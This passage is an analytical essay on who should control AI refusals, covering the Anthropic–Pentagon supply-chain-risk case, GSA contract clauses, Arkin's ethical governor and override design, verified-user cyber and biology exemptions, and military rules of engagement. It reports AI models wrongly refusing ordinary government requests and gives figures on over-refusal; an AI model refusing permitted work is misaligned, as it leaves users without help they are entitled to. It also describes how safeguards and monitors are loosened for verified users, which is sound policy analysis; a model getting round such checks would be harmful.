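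This argument is about future versions, because the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Lin had pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Katsas replied that the department can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". Testing would easily reveal a new Claude that refused to help with missile defense at all, though it might well miss a rare refusal. But the same is true of every company's models, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic was different because it had openly said which uses it objected to.

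The majority also relied on cases where Claude had refused government requests. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Claude also refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. As described, none of these cases involved autonomous killing or mass surveillance. They look like ordinary false vetoes, the kind that EdgeRunner's veterans found in nearly every model they tested. The refusals are a real problem for government users, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would train Claude to enforce its contract.

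The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces part of the opinion, in which the court argues from the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it contracts, and Hegseth acted only after the company refused the clause. This timing is good evidence that the refusal triggered the break, but it doesn't explain why he went beyond ending the contract and tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no basis in law.

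In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law also requires some kind of deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises a similar concern for other industries, including the question of whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would count as a supply-chain risk. The ruling gives AI companies a reason to remove even correct refusals from government models.

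Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflicting California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by December 5, so the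 Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it.

Neither court decided whether the two limits were wise. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals court held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. In April the same court had declined to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Courts can check whether officials followed the law when they took control of a veto, but these judges showed no wish to decide what it should block.

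### What other suppliers accepted

Google and OpenAI have made agreements with the Pentagon. Both say they share Anthropic's red lines against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, though Google's version bars these only "without appropriate human oversight".

The contracts reportedly differ over who controls the filters. According to Axios, which cites The Information, OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Google's deal also allows "all lawful use". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirational language with no legal force.

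If these reports are right, OpenAI kept the power to block requests, and Google gave up much of its own. But OpenAI could still set a very loose threshold, and it would have a commercial reason to do so if the Pentagon threatened to leave. Google's arrangement might produce fewer false vetoes for soldiers and perhaps more false permits, depending on what the government asks for and whether anyone measures the results. The public can't compare the two arrangements without the error rates at the settings each customer uses.

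The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the federal government, tried a more general solution. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft GSA contract clause from early 2026, stated that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". It added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior.

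Together, the two sentences seem to cover filters and usage policies but not trained refusals. That distinction would be odd, because a trained refusal can express the same company policy as a filter. The draft also didn't define "discretionary". No law requires a chatbot to refuse every dangerous chemistry question, so a filter that stops a clerk from getting nerve agent instructions might also count as discretionary. For such filters, the clause would in effect have moved the threshold so that nothing was blocked at any agency, unless the agency and its supplier agreed otherwise in an individual order.

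GSA dropped the ban on refusals from its second draft, published on June 17. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the new draft limits the government's license to the purpose of each contract and to the model's commercially available features. An agency would presumably get the product with its usual filters. The clause would still override conflicting company policies, so a supplier couldn't use its own terms to escape the remaining requirements, such as those on protecting government data. GSA took comments on the draft until August 3.

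### Should the government decide?

Michael argues for government control on the grounds that Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations, and no company should be able to add its own rules on top. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, made the case more carefully. He argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

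An army with four AI suppliers could end up with four sets of rules for the same war, written by unelected executives who could revise them at the next contract. Soldiers would suffer the consequences of false vetoes without any say in the rules. If the public thinks the military is too ready to fire, it can at least vote out the people in charge, which it can't do to a supplier's chief executive.

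But "any lawful use" mostly gives the decision to the Pentagon rather than to Congress. Axios reported that Congress was far from passing rules on military AI. On autonomous weapons, Michael pointed to the department's own regulations, which the department can rewrite without a vote. To remove obstacles to fielding AI, Hegseth's January memo created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The memo lists testing and certification among those obstacles. So the democratic argument is much stronger for limits that Congress has written than for whatever the department currently allows.

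A lawful use can also be one the model performs badly. The law of war requires an army to take care in identifying targets, but it doesn't determine whether τ should be 0.95 or 0.99, or whether Claude's certainty figures are accurate.

The argument also doesn't justify everything the Pentagon did. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to one of them. The government could have kept full control over its operations by buying a different model, without declaring the company a security risk.

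### Should the developer decide?

The developer's best argument is that it knows how the model fails. In an email on January 15, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. The Pentagon's timetable strengthens this argument. According to the January memo, the Pentagon wants new models in soldiers' hands within 30 days of public release, which leaves outsiders little time to discover a model's faults.

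This argument fits the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably tell a combatant from a civilian is a technical question, and the answer may change as models improve, but how much the government should be able to learn about its citizens is a political question, and Anthropic's engineers have no special authority to answer it. Anthropic's main objection to surveillance was that the law had fallen behind, although it also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

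A company doesn't need special authority to decline work it thinks is wrong, just as a printer can turn down a pamphlet without claiming to be a censor. That alone made Anthropic's refusal defensible, but it doesn't give Anthropic the right to decide what the Pentagon does with someone else's model.

The developer's knowledge is also incomplete. Anthropic knew how Claude behaved in its own tests, but it couldn't see the military's prompts, so it didn't know what share of them were dangerous or how refusals affected the people who got them. Developers also answer to their owners. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026, and its shareholders may one day prefer a $200 million contract to a contested principle. If its executives dropped both limits, no voter or court could stop them.

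### Splitting the decision

No single party has both the knowledge and the right incentives, so the work is better divided. Elected officials can decide which uses to forbid and roughly how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed one. The developer can measure both error rates at several settings and hand over the whole trade-off curve without knowing anything about a mission. The deploying organization can then choose a threshold within the permitted range and adjust it using labeled samples of its own traffic.

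Going outside that range should require approval from someone who doesn't gain from it. The casualty cutoff is a useful model, but a defense secretary who is pressing everyone to move faster is not a neutral judge of requests to loosen a veto. An inspector general or a congressional committee would be slower but would have less to gain. The commander could not change the threshold during a mission, which is already the case in Arkin's design because planners fix τ beforehand.

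Each side would also have to tell the other about changes. GSA's first draft required suppliers to report within seven days any change that weakened a model's guardrails. It didn't clearly cover changes that made a filter stricter, which the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. It also didn't require an agency to tell the developer when it loosened a filter, though the developer might be the only one able to say what the new setting would let through.

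## Designing overrides and exemptions

An override is a human decision to go ahead despite a veto, either in one case or for a whole class of users. If a veto has no override, people who keep running into false vetoes can only fix the problem by removing the veto altogether. Suppose a governor blocks 100 shots in a month and 80 of the blocks are mistakes. A unit that can't contest them one at a time will probably look for a way to disconnect the governor, which would also remove the 20 correct vetoes.

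An override can also be too easy. If it takes one click, and clicking has turned out fine four times out of five, people stop reading the warning. The veto remains in the safety documents but no longer stops people from doing what they want. A good override therefore takes enough effort that people don't use it automatically, but less than removing the veto would.

### The responsibility advisor

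In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan designed the responsibility advisor, a companion to the ethical governor. It explains to people what the robot may do, records that they accept responsibility for it, and manages overrides. Most of this happens in five steps before the mission.

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of his or her latest training, and a server checks them.
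2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The software shows each obligation, meaning each order that could call for lethal force, in plain language. The operator has to accept them one by one, and after each one sees related cases from the news with the laws that applied.
4. The software shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those as well.
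5. The operator types his or her name to take final responsibility, and the software passes the rules to the governor.

The operator has two overrides during the mission. "Don't shoot" is an emergency stop that one person can use immediately, without reading anything. "Shoot anyway" is deliberately slow. The software lists every prohibition the shot would violate, explains why, and shows the text of the law on request. The operator has to check off each prohibition.

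Firing then requires two keys, which are separate coded messages sent in the right order by two authorized people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The system reports the override to military lawyers and to international authorities. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped the report to lawyers would discourage illegal attacks.

The design combines the two overrides in one formula:

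final permission to fire = governor's permission XOR override

XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so the same override signal reverses the governor's decision, whether that was to permit or forbid firing. Taken literally, this is dangerous. Suppose an operator sees the robot about to fire at a truck and hits the override to stop it. If the governor detects a hospital at the same moment and withdraws permission, the override restores permission. The two-key rule should prevent the shot, because one person can't authorize it, but separate commands for "fire" and "hold" would be safer.

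Arkin and his coauthors turned to the political philosopher Michael Walzer for guidance on when anyone should use "shoot anyway". In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer distinguished four ways of treating the laws of war. People may ignore them when the expected benefits seem large enough, let them erode because the cause feels urgent, obey them whatever happens, or obey them until an "imminent catastrophe" leaves no choice. In Arkin's design, the robot always obeys the laws, though humans may perhaps break them in a catastrophe. The robot then counts as an extension of the soldiers who gave the order, and those soldiers bear the guilt.

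Arkin and colleagues generally recommend against using the firing override and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". The quoted claim is too strong, because a governor that misclassifies a farmer as a fighter will permit the shot even without an override.

### Objections to the advisor

Walzer's exception doesn't suit a drone operator's console. His main example was Britain in the early years of the Second World War, when it faced Nazi Germany almost alone. He thought bombing German cities might be defensible then, but that was a decision for a government. An operator and a captain can hardly judge whether their country's survival is at stake, and if a missile is 90 seconds away, they won't have time to check boxes. The example also shows how an exemption can stay in use after the reason for it has gone, since by Walzer's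 account most of the civilians killed in the bombing died after the emergency had passed.

Operators would much more often need to override the governor because its information is wrong. For example, its map might show a cemetery where there is now a parking lot. Firing there may break no law, but Arkin's design makes the operator go through the same procedure as for a deliberate violation. Separate procedures would be better, because correcting a fact requires evidence, such as a recent photograph and someone able to check it, while setting aside a law requires authority that no one at the console has. The lawyers reading the reports would also know which kind of override they were looking at.

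The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more fundamental criticism in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011). Matthias argues that the comparison with a steam engine's governor is misleading because it hides a clash of interests. An engine's owner wants the steady speed that the governor provides, but the people operating an armed robot may want to take the shot that its governor forbids. Matthias concludes that this makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

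The two-key rule partly answers this objection, because it requires a second person and leaves a record. But an operator and an immediate superior are on the same mission and may well want the same shot. The only outsiders in the design are the international authorities, and an army could delete that part of the software. Still, "impossible" seems too strong, because armies do restrain their own soldiers through lawyers and courts-martial, whose interests differ from those of a unit under fire. The objection is strongest when the commander who wants the shot also controls the governor, and it weakens as the person holding the second key is further removed from the mission.

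Matthias also denies that moral behavior consists of correcting deviations from a reference action, as a governor corrects an engine's speed. He thinks this leaves out conscience and dissent. Arkin's robot refuses unlawful orders, but only on programmed grounds, whereas a soldier can refuse an order that every written rule permits. The "don't shoot" override leaves some room for conscience, because an operator who is watching can stop a lawful attack for any reason.

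Matthias's last objection is that experimental robot controllers could regulate the battlefield without public scrutiny. The advisor doesn't help with this, since it explains the rules to the operator, not the public. No redesign of the override would satisfy Matthias. In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he told Reisener and Lehr that autonomous war robots would be justifiable only in an alternative universe.

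Arkin and colleagues wrote before this critique, but they do answer an earlier argument by Matthias. He argued that when a machine learns, its operator can no longer predict what it will do, so it seems unjust to hold the operator responsible. Arkin and colleagues reply that the governor's rules never change during a mission, and that the operator can read any change before the next one. This reply works for the rules but not for λ, the governor's certainty about a target, if λ comes from perception software that learned from examples and that nobody can read in the same way.

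They give a similar answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that holding a commander responsible for a robot's war crime would be unjust to both the commander and the victims. Their answer is that the problem is solvable if the commander explicitly accepts responsibility beforehand. But typing a name shows only that the commander is willing to take the blame. Sparrow's concern was whether the blame would be fair, which depends on how well the commander could foresee what the robot would do.

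The evidence that the advisor works is thin. An experimenter posed as a new user and tried two missions, the Taliban funeral and one based on a video in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man. The software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. Arkin's team did not test whether people who read these screens obey the law more often than people who don't, leaving that to later experiments.

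### Drug alerts and a disabled brake

Hospitals have much more experience with overrides. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is too high for someone with damaged kidneys, and the doctor can usually click past the warning. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

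A high override rate could mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are bad. Karen Nanji and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a 2014 study of outpatient care, where clinicians had overridden 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate, but the figure varied widely by type of alert. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts, yet reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. The override rates alone therefore didn't show that the allergy alerts were mostly useless and the kidney alerts mostly useful.

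Making an override difficult can also cause harm. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop" on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can make it cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. If the alert had been judged only by how often clinicians obeyed it, those delays would have counted as successes.

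Engineers can also weaken a protection in advance so that no one has to override it. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report describes two such changes. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Uber's engineers had also made their software wait one second before any emergency maneuver, because they feared it would brake hard for hazards that weren't there. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over.

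The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. It determined that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the one-second wait began, during which the car traveled about 60 feet. By the end of the wait, braking could not prevent the crash, and in that situation the software was programmed only to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

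Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own braking system, which avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second wait and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which suggests it could have kept both protections from the start.

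Both histories apply to AI vetoes in one respect, because frequent false alarms lead reasonable people to weaken a protection. The Uber case also shows that a human backup is of little use unless somebody checks that the human is paying attention. The second key in Arkin's design could fail in the same way if the superior approves whatever appears on the screen.

The hospital figures apply less well to AI vetoes. Doctors want their patients to live, and a pharmacist or nurse may still catch a bad order after an override, whereas a commander may want the forbidden shot, and nobody can stop it once it is fired. The difference is greatest for chatbots, because the person asking for the override may be the attacker the veto is meant to stop.

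### Exemptions for verified users

AI companies check some users in advance and relax the veto for everything those users ask in a given field. They can't put an "answer anyway" button next to a refusal, because attackers would use it too. If the check cuts the share of attackers from one in 1,000 among all users to one in 100,000 among approved users, it justifies a much looser threshold for the approved group.

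Security professionals need exemptions most. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February and added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

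| Tier | Who can get it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, Defense** | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws |
| **Anthropic, Red Team** | Organizations, up to 75 people | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code |
| **Anthropic, Specialized** | Organizations, up to 25 people | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| **OpenAI, Daybreak Blue** | Individuals and organizations | Defensive work much like Anthropic's first tier |
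| **OpenAI, Daybreak Red** | Businesses | Advanced testing, with models trained to refuse less |

Anthropic asks individuals applying for its lowest tier for a government photo ID, and companies for a business registration. A decision is due in about two days. An in-house team applying for the Red Team tier must also give evidence of its company's security program and its own skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test beforehand. The US government helps review applications for the Specialized tier. In an October version of its rules, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

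A thief who stole an exempt account would also get its exemption. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from September 1, 2026, individual members had to log in with a physical security key or return to standard access.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how exemptions change the response to a request. A user wants to check that a fix works and asks for code that exploits a published flaw. The standard system flags the chat or offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a practice server to try it on. If the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, GPT‑5.5 with trusted access declines, but the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber sets up the attack. The request doesn't show that the user has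 permission to attack the website, so OpenAI has to rely on the check it made when it approved the account.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives completion rates on an internal set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model. Nearly all of the blocking on these requests must therefore come from the model's trained refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

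Blue may still be useful despite these figures, because most defenders rarely need such requests. The test measures only how often a model answers, so the 95% is not evidence of safety. One of OpenAI's examples is a tool that gets past the Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies. A professional tester may need that tool, but someone stealing accounts would want it too.

Both companies still limit what approved users can do. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access. It also warns that approved users will still run into some mistaken blocks. OpenAI's exemption is off by default, so approved users generally have to switch it on for a request. OpenAI has also kept its strongest models out of the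 lower tier. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had its standard safeguards even for Blue members.

Relaxing a model's refusals also removes a protection against the model's own mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that such models carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and it strongly encourages members who use its coding tool to turn on a second veto, which reviews risky actions before the model takes them.

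Biology has similar programs. OpenAI reviews institutions' biosafety and security controls, then grants selected ones access to more detailed answers on dual-use topics. Anthropic offers Mythos and other models with looser biology safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and that only verified users get Mythos.

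Public evidence on abuse by verified users is scarce. The companies' program pages don't give how many members they have removed or what share of members' requests were harmful. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse does show a weakness in checking people by profession. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company banned the accounts in five cases of research that could support biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not say that they intended harm.

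The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a scientist who used Claude on a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system, apparently for a military research body. Such a person could pass a check of identity and qualifications. The institution and the purpose are what matter, but the scientists in these cases had hidden their purpose. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity.

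None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos. They provide little evidence of how often verified members misuse an exemption, but they suggest that a company has to keep monitoring members after approving them.

Exemptions can also grow very large outside any such program. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If one in a million of those exchanges had been harmful, there would have been 133 false permits.

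### Signs that an override has become routine

A high override rate is the obvious sign, but it isn't enough on its own, as the drug alerts show. Setting A in the earlier threshold example blocked 9,999 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones. We can compare two teams of trained reviewers who are able to override those blocks, one that reviews carefully and one that approves every request.

| | Careful team | Team that approves everything |
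|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests released | 9,000 | 9,999 |
| Harmful requests released | 10 | 95 |
| Override rate | 89% | 100% |
| Share of overrides that were wrong | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmful requests still blocked | 85 | 0 |

The second team can truthfully report that more than 99% of its overrides were right, although it has abolished the filter. A low share of wrong overrides is therefore reassuring only if people also overrode few of the correct vetoes. The careful team overrode 11% of them, and the second team overrode 100%. A company or an army can estimate this percentage by planting test cases.

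Decision time is easy to record and can show when an override was approved without being read. If a shot would violate three prohibitions and each explanation runs to 60 words, reading them takes about 45 seconds, so if both keyholders sign within five seconds, neither has read them. A slow decision is weaker evidence that they did, because the operator may have been doing something else. It also helps to record how often the second keyholder refuses. A superior who has approved all 500 requests may have seen only good ones, but test requests that should be refused would soon show whether the superior is checking them.

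All of these figures should be broken down by rule, unit and time of day. A rule that everyone overrides is probably wrong. If one unit overrides every rule, the problem is more likely in the unit. An override rate that rises toward the end of a shift suggests that people are tired.

Under a standing exemption, nobody decides on individual requests, so there are no decision times to measure. The company can run its ordinary classifier on verified users' requests without blocking anything, and have experts read a sample of what it flags. It can also count the verified users who have gone months without sending anything the standard filter would block, since they get no benefit from an exemption that still creates a risk if their accounts are stolen. OpenAI can also count the users who turn its switch on and never turn it off, because they have turned a control meant for single requests into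 a permanent exemption.

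## Judging military requests for looser limits

Officers who want looser limits usually say the existing ones make missions fail or get soldiers killed. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, retired US Air Force general David Deptula argues that most proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons would weaken national security and put more lives at risk. He questions the morality of a policy that avoids possible harm to bystanders but lets an enemy commit atrocities that are certain to happen.

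The logs of an ethical governor would be the easiest way to test this, but no fielded ethical governor has a public record, so nobody outside a military can say how often one blocked a legitimate shot or what happened next. The available evidence comes from rules of engagement that people apply and, more recently, from AI-assisted targeting.

Deptula's own career includes a case where the mission succeeded without a looser limit. He commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where the Iraqi military put air defenses beside sites that the laws of war protect. Explosive bombs would have been illegal there, so he had his aircraft destroy the air defenses with inert ones. A simple count of blocked strikes would have made these look like missions that the rules had prevented.

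### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that allowed air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds only under a few conditions, some of which the published version left out. He argued largely that civilian deaths turned Afghans against the coalition, so a strike that won a firefight could still help lose the war. The directive made an exception for self-defense when nothing else would counter the threat.

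Many soldiers hated the new rules. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed American and Afghan troops near the village of Ganjgal. Jonathan Landay, a McClatchy reporter who was with the troops, wrote that commanders cited the rules when they refused repeated requests for artillery, although the troops had told them the targets were not near the village. Four Americans died there and a fifth died later of his wounds. In 2010 Michael Hastings reported in Rolling Stone that a unit had repeatedly asked to demolish an abandoned house because the Taliban used it as a fighting position. Its superiors refused, and a soldier from the unit died at the house.

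Hastings also saw a laminated card that told soldiers to patrol only where they were reasonably certain they would not need lethal force to defend themselves. The published directive contains no such rule. Its self-defense exception also seems to cover the troops at Ganjgal, and the military investigation blamed negligent leadership in the command post. Officers further down the chain had apparently added their own safety margins. When General David Petraeus took over in 2010, he kept most of the restrictions but barred subordinate commanders from tightening them without his approval. This was a sensible response to the complaint because it removed some false vetoes without changing the rule.

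The overall numbers don't show whether the directive led to more soldiers' deaths. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to the coalition and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. American military deaths rose from about 155 to about 500 over the same period, as critics of the directive pointed out. But the number of American troops roughly tripled, and they moved into Taliban-held areas. More than half of the deaths in 2010 came from homemade bombs, which a rule about air strikes could affect only indirectly.

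### Does restraint protect soldiers?

Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested McChrystal's argument in 2010, using military records of attacks and civilian casualties. They matched Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence, then compared those where coalition forces had recently harmed civilians with those where they had not. A typical incident led to about six more attacks in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. They found no similar long-run reaction in Iraq.

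This estimate can go straight into the threshold formula. Suppose that a fighter who escapes because of a false veto takes part in two more attacks. An army that cared about nothing except attacks on its own side would then count a false permit as three times as bad as a false veto, and it should hold fire whenever the chance of hitting civilians is above 25%. Any concern for the civilians themselves lowers that figure. (The two attacks are invented, and an army would need to estimate them for each kind of target. A bomb maker may well be responsible for 50.)

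Condra and Shapiro looked at Iraq more closely in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), using data on violence from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. The reaction against the coalition did not appear in religiously mixed areas, and the reaction against the insurgents did not appear in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had the most support. Condra and Shapiro think civilians respond by giving or withholding information. Later work by Andrew Shaver and Shapiro supports this, finding that tips to coalition forces fell after those forces killed civilians.

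In *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017), Felter and Shapiro used this research to defend "courageous restraint", the coalition's phrase for accepting some immediate risk to spare civilians. Their argument works in wars where civilians know where the bombs and the fighters are and can choose whether to tell anyone. It would apply much less to a tank battle in an empty desert or to missile defense. Felter was not a detached observer of the policy, since he had led a counterinsurgency advisory team in Afghanistan.

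Larry Lewis studied civilian casualties for the US military for many years. His 2013 review, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, drew on military records that most researchers never see. It found no sign that reducing civilian harm in Afghanistan had hurt the mission or led to more coalition deaths. Lewis also found that troops often harmed civilians because they had mistaken them for fighters. Better identification would reduce those deaths and, unlike a stricter rule, would also allow some correct shots that would otherwise be blocked.

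Commanders didn't assign restraint at random in any of these studies, and a district where a strike killed civilians may have been getting more violent anyway. Matching on past trends helps only if those trends predicted later violence. Lewis's comparison over time is also hard to interpret because the troop surge happened in the same years.

Two studies by the political scientist Jason Lyall complicate the case for restraint. In Chechnya, he compared villages Russian artillery shelled more or less at random with similar villages it did not shell. Insurgent attacks fell by about 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. In Afghanistan, he examined almost 23,000 air strikes and shows of force between 2006 and 2011. Insurgent attacks increased for at least 90 days after strikes, but civilian casualties explained little of the increase. Lyall thinks insurgents were trying to show that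 the bombing hadn't weakened them.

The Chechen result is a good reason not to base the whole case for restraint on military advantage, because shelling villages at random is a crime even if it works. For a reviewer, the research mainly undermines the assumption that a looser rule must save soldiers. In Afghanistan, looser rules probably led to some soldiers' deaths, and Lewis found no sign that tighter rules did. But a district average can hide individual cases like Ganjgal, where a refusal very likely led to deaths.

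### Iraq and Syria, 2016 and 2017

The US loosened its limits on strikes during the war against Islamic State. USA Today reported in April 2016 that commanders could approve strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians in certain areas, when the usual limit had been close to zero. In December 2016 a new directive let officers closer to the fighting approve strikes without going through a central cell in Baghdad. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said in May 2017 that the rules of engagement had not changed, although President Trump had delegated more authority to commanders. Delegating approval to lower ranks can let more strikes through even when the rules stay the same.

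Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, estimated that the coalition killed at least 3,900 civilians in Iraq and Syria in 2017, about three times its minimum estimate for 2016. The looser limits can't explain all of the increase, because the fighting had moved into crowded cities, where Islamic State kept families from leaving. Strikes under the same rules would have killed more people there than in open country.

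In March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on two snipers on a roof in western Mosul. The building collapsed and at least 105 civilians died. The US investigation concluded that the bomb had set off explosives Islamic State had placed inside, though some residents disputed this. It also concluded that nobody involved in the strike knew civilians were sheltering there, so the expected number of deaths was far below any limit, old or new. A stricter limit would not have stopped the strike, but watching the building for longer might have.

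The coalition's official figures also understated its errors. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017). They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. A commander who relied on the official figures would have thought there was plenty of room to loosen the rules.

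### Gaza and Lavender

Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023. That afternoon, according to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. Previously, it had allowed many strikes only if it expected no civilian harm. On October 8, the command limited the total number of civilians endangered to 500 a day, then removed that limit within two days. Senior officers could approve strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 people. The military told the Times that it had consistently followed the law and that the conflict was unprecedented.

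In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army gave sweeping approval to use its lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The reported limit for a strike on a junior fighter was 15 or 20 civilian deaths.

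The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it is lawful. In both accounts, software organized the information and a human made the final decision, but they differ on how much checking the human did. The military has not released records that would settle this.

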